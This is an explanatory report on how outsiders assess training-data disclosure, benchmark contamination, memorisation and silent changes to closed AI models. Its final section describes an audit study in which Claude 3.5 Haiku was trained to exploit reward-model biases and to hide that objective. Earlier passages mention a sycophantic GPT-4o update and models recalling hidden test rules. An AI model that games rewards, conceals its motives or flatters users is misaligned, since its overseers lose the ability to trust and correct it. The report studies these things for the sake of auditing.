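Most of the public scrutiny of quality has come from a small group of researchers. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, broke the template down into 242 checks. An evaluator gives each check 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unusable, then multiplies by a weight for importance. Each check belongs to one of six dimensions, which the researchers combine into two scores:

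- Transparency is the average of clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness.
- Usefulness is the average of accessibility and comprehension.

They calculate both for the whole document and for seven parts of its contents, average the results and convert them to letter grades.

In January 2026, nearly six months after the duty began, the researchers could find only five documents to grade:

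| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A (93%) | A+ (97%) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | B+ (88%) | C+ (71%) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ (87%) | A (95%) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ (83%) | B+ (86%) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D (33%) | F (25%) |

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) included Microsoft's Phi-4 document in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* because it looked like a summary under the Act, although Microsoft had not labelled it as one. Microsoft answered the document's question about the use of public data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The researchers found no such document from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They point out that if small teams can write a decent summary, well-funded companies can too.

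The large companies did eventually publish. The researchers' public tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries on December 2, 2026. The lab had graded 64 of them, including these:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Adobe Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
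| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. DeepSeek-V4 did worse than all of them despite being an open-weight model, so releasing the weights doesn't guarantee a good summary.

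The lab also listed 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It calls this analysis preliminary. Some of the missing summaries may exist but not have been found, and one summary can cover several models if its contents would be the same for each. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna and might not need another for Sol if it built Sol from Luna without significant changes. The true number could also be higher, because the 46 include no models from the Chinese companies Alibaba or Moonshot, and neither company appears among those with summaries.

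### How much the grades mean

A low grade does not prove that a company broke the law, because a summary that met only the legal minimum would lose marks. The researchers count the template's optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward developers who volunteer more. They also ignore any field that doesn't apply. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires little. Its summary scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight parts, though readers learn less from it about the training data than they would from a long list of scraped websites.

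Small differences between grades are probably not meaningful. One researcher scored each summary and a second checked the scores with the first, so their agreement is weak evidence that two people working separately would have agreed. Some of the totals also differ from the simple averages described in the method. For example, SmolLM has usefulness scores for five parts. Their average is 70%, but the paper reports a total of 86%.

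More importantly, the grades measure the documents rather than the data. "Correctness" is one of the dimensions, but a grader who can't see the training data can only look for contradictions in a summary and compare it with other public information. A detailed, well-organised summary could get an excellent grade even if it left out an embarrassing dataset.

Even so, the gap between what Pleias and OpenAI publish about their training data is clearly large, and the lab can point to specific missing information.

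### Crawl versions, domains and careful wording

Many developers train on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that its operators update periodically. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises most summaries for mentioning Common Crawl without giving the version. A researcher who knew the version could download it and search for the source of a model's odd phrase or mistaken fact. A match would identify a possible source, but it wouldn't show that the text survived the developer's filtering or influenced the model.

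The lab also found in August that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires developers to list the top domains. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's summaries contained no information about scraped domains. Some companies, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers, so website owners cannot block them by name.

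Other passages are worded so carefully that they commit the company to very little. Anthropic wrote that it collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content. Neither phrase shows what the company did for the model in question. Google covered a whole family of models with one document, even though the lab thinks they differ significantly in how Google trained them. Anthropic and Mistral did better by publishing separate summaries for related models, which often revealed important differences between them.

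Finding the documents took the lab a lot of work. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation. The lab found some other companies' summaries more or less by accident.

TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) describes a report in which the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, criticised privacy notices for statements such as "training data may incidentally include personal data". Ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since improved their data protection practices or promised to.

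### Why developers hold back

The companies have said little publicly about why their EU summaries are so thin. Blankvoort and colleagues report that in January, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. In August, Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none immediately replied. Blankvoort and colleagues also offered to discuss their findings with the four developers that had published labelled summaries by January. By the time they wrote, only the Apertus team had responded, and it agreed with the criticisms.

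The usual argument for publishing less is that the choice and treatment of training data are trade secrets. Developers spend heavily on deciding what to collect, what to discard and how to combine the rest, and a competitor that knew these decisions could copy them. This is a good reason to keep the exact mix private, which the EU template already allows. The argument is weak for withholding the version of a public archive or the name of a crawler, since crawlers normally identify themselves to every site they visit.

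Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) goes further, arguing that properly completed summaries would reveal no real secrets because all the large developers pretrain on whatever public data they can get, which is much the same for all of them. The developers may be reluctant to admit this. The argument is plausible, but nobody can check it until several companies publish their lists of domains.

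Fear of lawsuits seems to explain developers' vagueness about training data better than secrecy for its own sake does. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright cases have given developers a reason to disclose less. In 2025, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case, brought by authors. A company that describes its data vaguely risks a fine that the Commission may never impose, but naming a dataset full of copyrighted books could give evidence to the company's opponents in court.

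According to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026), an EU consultation that closed on November 3 included proposals for independent audits and for a legal presumption, linked to the transparency duties, that a developer had used a copyright holder's work. The developer would then have to prove that it hadn't. The Commission has not said which options it prefers.

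Developers can also defend themselves by pointing to the wording of the law, since "sufficiently detailed" and "generally comprehensive" leave plenty of room for disagreement. That defence is weaker where the template is specific, as it is about domains and crawlers.

### The first filings in California

California's law, known as AB 2013, gives developers more room. It took effect on January 1, 2026 and requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system offered to the public since January 2022. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the 12 categories of information that a developer must cover, and notes that the law does not define how much detail is enough. It differs from the EU template in several ways:

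| Subject | EU template | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Large public datasets and the most heavily scraped domains | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Size | Three very broad ranges for each type of content | Number of data points, which may be a general range |
| Cleaning and filtering | Steps related to copyright and illegal content | Any cleaning or modification, and its purpose |
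| Reason for using the data | No general requirement | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose |

On paper, the last two rows make the California law more promising for explaining a model's behaviour. If a developer had to say that it filtered out angry forum posts to make its assistant calmer, outsiders would have a hypothesis to test.

PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) compares the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI wrote a short narrative, while Anthropic went through the categories in order and gave slightly more context, including that it gathers public data with a general-purpose crawler. Neither company named a dataset. Both listed broad categories, such as public information, data from partners and synthetic data, and stated that some of the material may be protected by copyright.

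These categories are nearly the same as those OpenAI had already used voluntarily. Its documentation for GPT-5, which Open Future quotes in full, describes the training data in one sentence that would fit almost any commercial model: public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate.

xAI has challenged the law in court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its right to free speech. As Orr reports, a federal court in California denied the challenge in March, and xAI is appealing. The company has nevertheless published EU summaries for some of its models. The lab gave the one for Grok 4.5 a C for both transparency and usefulness, so on usefulness it did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra's.

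### A falling average

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, is the best-known attempt to track disclosure over time. It scores developers on 100 indicators, from data sources to how people use their products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least.

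The drop of about 18 points is an unreliable measure of how much transparency has declined, because the index changed in several ways. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the 2025 edition was the first with new indicators, and that the researchers deliberately made several of them harder to satisfy. A company that published the same information in both years could have lost points.

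The 2025 index also covered different companies. Several from the 2024 edition were missing, and four of the 13 were new: DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Leaving out the new companies raises the 2025 average to about 49, which removes roughly half of the drop.

Finally, some companies cooperated less. In 2024, all nine companies that appear in both editions wrote reports for the index, often with information that had not been public before. Mistral and Anthropic did not write one in 2025, so the researchers compiled what they could find. Mistral's score fell by 37 points. Refusing to provide a report makes a company less transparent, but it doesn't withdraw information the company has already published.

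Some of the decline in disclosure is clearly real. For example, in 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy its training took, but in 2025 it did not. The researchers could find out how much of the overall decline is real by scoring the companies' 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators.

There does not seem to be a newer edition than the December 2025 one, which Orr was still citing at the end of October 2026. The published scores therefore predate nearly all the large companies' EU summaries. A company can also score well in the index without publishing EU summaries for all its models. IBM and Writer came first and second, but the AI Accountability Lab lists four IBM models and two from Writer among those with no EU summary.

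### If a developer filled in every field

The template covers the content that goes into training, but it has no field for the scores used to train a model to prefer some of its own answers over others, or for the instructions given to human raters. A perfectly completed summary for GPT-5.5 would have named the public datasets, listed hundreds of thousands of websites and confirmed that OpenAI used synthetic data and its customers' conversations, but it would not have mentioned that one reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins.

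Individual training examples would be just as hard to find. A summary would only name or describe the much larger dataset containing the 250 or so examples behind Tülu 3's mistakes about inventors. Murray and colleagues could find those examples only because the data was public. If a summary names a public dataset, a researcher can download and search it, but the fine-tuning data for commercial models is mostly private, and the template protects private data the most.

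A summary also could not explain why two models differ if their summaries are the same. The Commission lets developers use one document for several models in that situation. The models might still behave very differently, because the developer could have mixed the same sources in different proportions or rewarded different answers. If Open Future is right that the large companies all pretrain on much the same public data, the same problem arises when comparing models from different companies. If Claude and GPT-6 give different advice about a loan, the difference would then come mostly from the filtering, the mix and the later stages of training, which are the areas where the template requires the least information.

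Orr adds that even a much more detailed list of contents would not reveal why a company collected one page and not another. Research suggests that web crawlers' rules can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites run by institutions. Knowing a developer's rules might help explain why its model has more information about some subjects than others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run crawlers, but none has explained how its crawlers choose pages.

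A complete summary could still narrow the search for the source of a behaviour. If a developer stopped collecting data in March, its model can't have picked up a phrase from a page first published in June. The field for synthetic data may be the most useful for explaining behaviour, because a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's habits. If a rival company's assistant began to talk about goblins, and the summary listed GPT-5.4 as a source of its training text, researchers could first check whether the habit came from GPT-5.4.

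## Testing a closed model whose data and version are unknown

A closed model that saw the test questions in training may simply recall the answers. Even a complete summary of its training data would rarely reveal whether a particular question was in that data. Outsiders also can't be sure that a model's name refers to the same system from one month to the next.

### Test questions in the training data

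Researchers call a benchmark contaminated if a model trained on its questions or answers. Contamination inflates scores and can spoil experiments on explanations. Chlenski and colleagues, for example, deleted sentences from BoolQ passages and measured how much the answers changed. If a model learned the answer to a BoolQ question in training, deleting the sentence that contains the evidence may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use such evidence.

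By February 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public Python projects. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some problems or of their official fixes.

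Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini wrote out the official fix, including line numbers it could hardly have guessed. Opus quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word, but the fix deleted those lines, so they had already been in the project's public code. Opus had evidently trained on the project, though not necessarily on the solution.

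GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description did not ask for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter. An outsider would have seen the correct answer and at most a summary of this reasoning.

Open base models allow a more systematic check. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four of them a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. It counted another question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options and the official answer, none of which were in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and copied a misspelling of "example".

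| Base model | Share of HumanEval reproduced | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last. This is probably too harsh, since ERNIE could have solved some of these problems without having seen them. However, the adjustment also misses any question that a model memorised but didn't reproduce. Some matches don't require memorisation. WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model can turn one into the other, and all four models appeared to leak 13 to 14% of it.

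Outsiders can't easily run this test on a commercial model. The test requires a model that keeps writing until it reaches a length limit, but chat models normally stop once they have answered.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest method measures how well the model predicts the text. For a text of n tokens:

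loss = −(1/n) × sum over tokens of log P(token | earlier tokens)

A low loss means the model predicts the text well, perhaps because it trained on it. But a list of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 would also have a low loss, even if no training document contained it. The researcher therefore needs to compare the text's loss with the loss on similar texts that were certainly not in the training data.

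Fair comparison texts are hard to find. Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether a model was trained on its 2024 articles. It compares the model's loss on those articles with the loss on last month's, which came out too late for training. The new articles mention new people and events, so the model would probably have a higher loss on them even if it had never seen any of the newspaper's work. Unpublished drafts from 2024 would be a better comparison, but few people have hundreds of those.

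Researchers call this kind of mismatch distribution shift, and *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) identifies it as one way contamination detectors fail. The study ran two detectors on Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 models and found signs that most families had been exposed to at least some benchmarks. One detector's results indicated that Gemma 3 had not been trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Nobody outside the companies could check either finding, and the researchers describe the signals as suggestive rather than definitive.

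The APIs of most leading closed models return no log-probabilities, so outsiders can't calculate the loss. They can instead use a test that needs only text, in which they hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. A model may be able to work out the right answer from the question, but usually not the exact wording of a wrong one, so a match suggests memorisation. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were much worse at this on newly generated questions than on established benchmarks. The researchers suspect that patterns in some of the new questions helped the models guess, so this test also needs a baseline.

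### What a reproduced passage proves

The best evidence an outsider can get that a model was trained on a book is a long passage of the book reproduced word for word. Suppose a model that had never seen the book could predict each next word correctly half the time, which is a high estimate. Its chance of producing a given 100-word passage would be 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. A model that had memorised the passage might produce it easily, so a single success is close to conclusive, provided the model can't look the text up online.

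In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models the opening of a book, asked them to continue it word for word and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 both complied with a plain request. In the best runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%.

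These results show that the passages were in the training data in nearly the same form, but they don't show where the developers got them. A model could have learned parts of a famous book from web pages that quote it. The researchers mostly chose books that an open Llama model was known to have memorised heavily, and most of their attempts still recovered no more than 10% of a book.

Failing to extract a passage from a model is weak evidence that the model was not trained on it. Suppose a model can reproduce 5% of the passages it trained on, and a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain passage was in the training data. If the researcher tries to extract the passage and fails, that chance drops only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 1), or about 49%.

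A model may also fail to reproduce a memorised passage by chance. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it will produce a particular 50-token passage with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about once in 200 attempts. With an open-weight model, a researcher can calculate this probability directly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Llama 3 models had memorised some books about ten times as much as the researchers' worst-case estimates. Through a text-only API, a researcher would have to estimate the probability by repeating the prompt many times, and a filter might block the passage even when the model produced it.

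Membership tests and extraction attempts can also disagree. Liu and colleagues, who compared commercial APIs, prove that a low risk of one doesn't guarantee a low risk of the other. Suppose training on an email raises the chance that a model will write it from one in a trillion to one in a billion. That thousandfold increase is strong evidence of membership, but seeing the email would still take about a billion attempts. For a stock phrase that any model completes half the time, training might raise the chance to 60%. The model will produce the phrase readily, but this is little evidence that it trained on a particular document.

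### New questions and altered ones

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. OpenAI now recommends investing in privately written tests such as GDPval, in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. For public comparisons, it has moved to SWE-bench Pro. The same search for contamination found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

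Private questions have drawbacks. Other researchers have to trust whoever holds them, and the provider receives a copy as soon as someone sends them through its API. New questions may also be harder than old ones, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that the old score was inflated.

Testers can also alter familiar questions. The MaxxBench benchmark changes the requirements or starting code in 89 existing programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot, scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may be harder, which could explain part of the drop. But both models had done well on very similar tasks, so some of their original success was probably specific to the benchmark.

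The researchers also looked for signs that Kimi had learned the rules of hidden tests. On 9 of 63 tasks, a judge model flagged Kimi's output for stating a requirement that appeared only in those tests, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When a separate probe asked for four-part harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi listed all four vocal ranges that the tests would check. This isn't conclusive, because standard vocal ranges are in any harmony textbook. An earlier experiment provides stronger evidence. Researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi still followed the old rule. Outsiders could try the same kind of edit on a closed model.

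### One name, many services

The system behind a model's name can change while the name stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that providers can change the weights, standing instructions, filters, software or hardware separately and without announcing it. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. Researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier couldn't tell from the name whether their findings still applied.

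Dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, are supposed to solve this problem. To test how stable they are, Ristea and Mavroudis recorded system_fingerprint, a code that one of OpenAI's older APIs attaches to each response to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times to each of six model names. The four dated names each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of any name's responses.

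This means an outsider can't use the code to confirm that two experiments ran on the same system. It doesn't show that OpenAI changed the weights, because the code can also change with the servers or software, and the researchers did not test whether the answers changed when the code did. OpenAI has deprecated the field that contains the code, and its newer API omits it.

Many companies can also offer the same open-weight model under the same name. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied such services in the last quarter of 2025, using data from AI Ping, which routes requests to them. Of the 29 providers they studied, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. For popular models, most listed prices were within 5% of the official price, but providers differed much more in speed, the length of prompt they accepted and how they reported errors.

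When a request failed, some providers returned an empty message marked as a success. A script that doesn't check for empty messages would record this as a wrong answer from the model. The study does not test whether the providers used identical weights, and several of its authors belong to the AI Ping team, which benefits if customers think the choice of provider matters. Still, anyone who studies an open model through a hosted API, as Chlenski and colleagues did with their larger Llama models, should record which company served it.

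### Detecting a change from the answers

Researchers can test for a change by comparing two batches of answers to the same prompts. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, convert each answer into a list of numbers and calculate:

E = 2 × (average distance between batches) − (average distance within batch 1) − (average distance within batch 2)

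If nothing has changed, answers from different batches should be about as far apart as answers from the same batch, and E should be close to 0. To find out how large E could be by chance, the researchers shuffle the answers between the batches many times and recalculate E each time. Each check uses 800 short answers.

In November 2025, their system recorded a change at nearly every check of the model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct on the provider DeepInfra, and none on the service run by the model's creator, Moonshot. In December, it flagged another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to different hardware after a failure. The test correctly detected a change but couldn't have identified the cause.

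A cheaper test uses prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. The ratio of their probabilities is exp((logit₁ − logit₂) / T), where T is the temperature. Suppose an update moves two tied logits apart by 0.01. At T = 1, the ratio becomes 1.01, a change too small to notice. At T = 0.001, it becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the model almost always chooses the same token instead of alternating between the two.

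In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found such prompts for 78% of 131 commercial services. They monitored 53 services from an earlier sample for 23 days and detected lasting changes in 8. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a completely different model.

This test requires a very low temperature and a visible first token, and GPT-6 Astra allows neither. The 800-response test should still work on it, though hidden reasoning would raise the price. Each check would cost $16 at Claude Fable 5.2's price if each response used 500 tokens.

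Log-probabilities make monitoring much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" and compared the average log-probabilities of the reply's first token. In controlled tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's price. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned log-probabilities.

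### Checking whether two APIs serve the same model

The same kind of comparison can test whether a reseller provides the model it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared unofficial resellers with the official service and reported that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers that differed statistically from the official models' on two benchmarks. A reseller that passes the test could still be using a different model for other prompts.

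Failing the test doesn't prove that a provider is cheating, because honest providers can use different settings or software. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large differences even between copies of the same model on a reputable service. The test also usually missed quantization, in which a provider stores the weights less precisely to save money. For the smaller models, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time.

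*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test designed to tolerate honest differences. The auditor runs the advertised model on her own computer and measures how surprising it finds each response from the API. If s is a token's surprisal, or negative log-probability, and H is the surprisal the model would expect at that point, then:

z = sum(s − H) / √(sum of the variances of s)

The auditor first picks the temperature at which the z scores balance around zero, which accounts for changes that affect every response. She then counts the responses with z above 3. A provider that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model should produce more of these than expected.

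With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When another model supplied 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitution in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. Outsiders can't use this test to check that OpenAI is serving the real GPT-6, because they would need GPT-6's weights.

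### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a closed model answered 85% of a set of questions correctly in June and a researcher wants to know whether its accuracy has fallen to 80%. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The number of questions for each version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

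Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.85 and p₂ = 0.80:

n = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.0025 ≈ 900

With only 200 questions per version, she would have about a 26% chance of detecting the fall.

Asking both versions the same questions can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to detect a change. If the update made 8% of the answers wrong and corrected 3%, about 340 questions would be enough, because the researcher can ignore every question on which the versions got the same result. This works only if someone kept the old version's result for each question, not just the overall score.

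Changes in an explanation are harder to detect than changes in accuracy. In the bakery example, the assistant advised against the loan in 90% of runs with the missed payment and 20% of runs without it, a difference of 70 points. If an update changed these figures to 85% and 25%, the difference would fall to 60 points. By the same reasoning, detecting this change would take about 440 runs of each prompt on each version, or nearly 1,800 in total, and half of them would have to use the old version, which may no longer exist.

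### Findings that nobody can repeat

If a second researcher repeats the bakery experiment and finds that the missed payment makes a difference of only 20 points, there are at least three possible reasons. The first result may have been wrong, the two researchers may have used different methods, or the assistant may have changed. The second researcher could rule out the third reason by downloading the same weights if the model were open-weight, but she often can't with a closed model. Ristea and Mavroudis think the original claim then no longer refers to any system that people can identify.

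A model sometimes becomes unavailable soon after researchers test it. On November 29, 2025, less than three months after finishing their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues noticed that Claude's interface no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models they had tested. Anthropic's 2025 study of planted hints also used that model, and the study's result may not hold for Fable 5.2, which is several generations newer and shows less of its reasoning.

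The available methods also skew which models researchers study. Surrogate studies that need log-probabilities and the cheapest tests for whether a model has changed both leave out most of the newest models. As a result, some of the most detailed evidence about closed models concerns GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These models may differ from current ones in important ways, since neither generates a long chain of thought before answering.

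### What to record

A careful study of a closed model should keep:

- the model's full identifier, with its date if it has one, and the company that served it
- the time of every request
- all settings, including reasoning effort and anything left at its default
- the complete prompts, including standing instructions
- every output in full, with any reasoning summary, error or repeated attempt
- the scoring instructions and the version of any model used as a judge

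Researchers can easily overlook changes to the model used as a judge. CHIVE, for example, relied on two Claude models, so a change to either could alter the results even if the model under study stayed the same.

Ahmed and colleagues give the exact API names of their four models, although the names for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 contained no date. Knowing that commercial systems change, they did all their experiments within about a month. A researcher can also repeat a small set of control prompts at the start and end of a study. If the answers differ, she should suspect that the service has changed before interpreting any other difference.

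Saved outputs let other people check the analysis, but don't let them run new prompts on the old model. Repeating the main experiment on an open-weight model gives them an experiment they can rerun, though the results may not apply to the closed model.

Providers could offer better proof of which model version produced a response. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a system in which secure hardware signs each response with a key tied to a particular set of weights and software. Anyone could then check, without seeing the weights, that two responses came from the same configuration. Running this system at commercial scale would require specialised hardware and a lot of engineering, and outsiders would still have to trust the provider to set it up honestly.

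## One audit at two levels of access, and the access evaluators now have

Researchers can rarely measure how much they lose by studying a closed model from outside, because that requires two groups to study the same model with only one able to see how it was trained. Anthropic came close to this comparison in an experiment it published in March 2025, in which four teams investigated a model it had deliberately trained to misbehave. The three teams with access to the model's weights and a sample of its training data worked out the cause, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

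### A model with a planted cause

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores answers by imitating the preferences of human raters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models might have, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense, and a bias against answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

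The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages. They first continued its pretraining on documents that presented the biases as real. A language model had written these in many styles, including research abstracts, company memos and chat logs, and some cited an invented study from the University of Oxford. This training gave Haiku information about the biases, but it exploited them about as rarely as before. In the second stage, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of the 52 biases. They gave no reward for exploiting the other five and removed fine-tuning examples in which any of those five could have come up.

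Haiku began to exploit the other five anyway. For example, it started ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, which was one of the five preferences. Learning 47 separate habits would not by itself explain these new ones. When the researchers left out the invented documents but kept the rest of the training, these behaviours were much less common, so Haiku was apparently using what the documents had taught it about reward models.

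Another test used biases that appeared nowhere in the training. The researchers gave Haiku several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with blocks of code, and asked about a different article. Haiku sometimes added a pointless block of code to its answer. It followed the reported preferences more often when they were attributed to reward models than to mathematicians or academic reviewers, so the cause wasn't just that Haiku had become suggestible.

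Marks and colleagues conclude that Haiku had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. They use "objective" to mean a consistent pattern of behaviour across many settings, including new ones. Their conclusion is therefore a training explanation, and a model could fit it without explicitly representing a goal.

At first, Haiku's answers revealed all this when it was asked. That would have made the investigation too easy, so the researchers also trained it not to disclose the reason.

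### What the four teams found

The teams knew nothing about this training. They had about a day for an open-ended investigation. The organisers would then ask them to explain the verses about poems and list any behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the verses to Haiku's beliefs about reward models and identify more than 90% of the biases.

Teams 1 to 3 received the weights, about 70,000 supervised fine-tuning examples, about 10,000 reinforcement learning examples and 4.5 million pretraining texts. About 450 of the pretraining texts, or one in 10,000, were invented documents about the biases. Every team that succeeded made its breakthrough by finding one of these documents.

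| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Conversations with Haiku, then a sparse autoencoder | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Conversations with Haiku, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | API only | Did not find them | More than 14 | More than 70 |

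Team 4 noticed many oddities, including that Haiku's average rating of its own sycophancy was 8.5 out of 10. But the team identified less than 15% of the behaviours and never found their common cause. The API would have been enough in principle, since Haiku could list all 52 biases when asked about the Oxford study by name, but Team 4 didn't know the study existed.

The team also couldn't rule out that somebody had trained Haiku to show each odd behaviour individually. The other teams could check this by looking at the fine-tuning data, which contained no examples of poems with the extra verse.

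### How much four teams can show

Anthropic's blog post *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) calls access to the training data "crucial" but advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. Four teams are too few for a statistical comparison. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail regardless, the chance that it was the team with the API would be one in four.

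The teams were not evenly matched either. Teams 1 and 2 were originally a single team. One member in New York found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the California-based team had woken up, so the organisers split the team to let the others continue. Team 4 consisted of researchers from outside Anthropic and had one day for the second part of the investigation instead of two. It still put in at least seven times as many hours as team 3, so lack of effort doesn't explain its failure.

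Team 3 provides the best clue to which kind of access mattered. It had Haiku's weights but only sent the model prompts, as team 4 did. Apart from the people, the main difference between the two teams was that team 3 had the training data. People who download an open-weight model usually have the weights without the data. No team was in that position, so we don't know whether the weights alone would have been enough.

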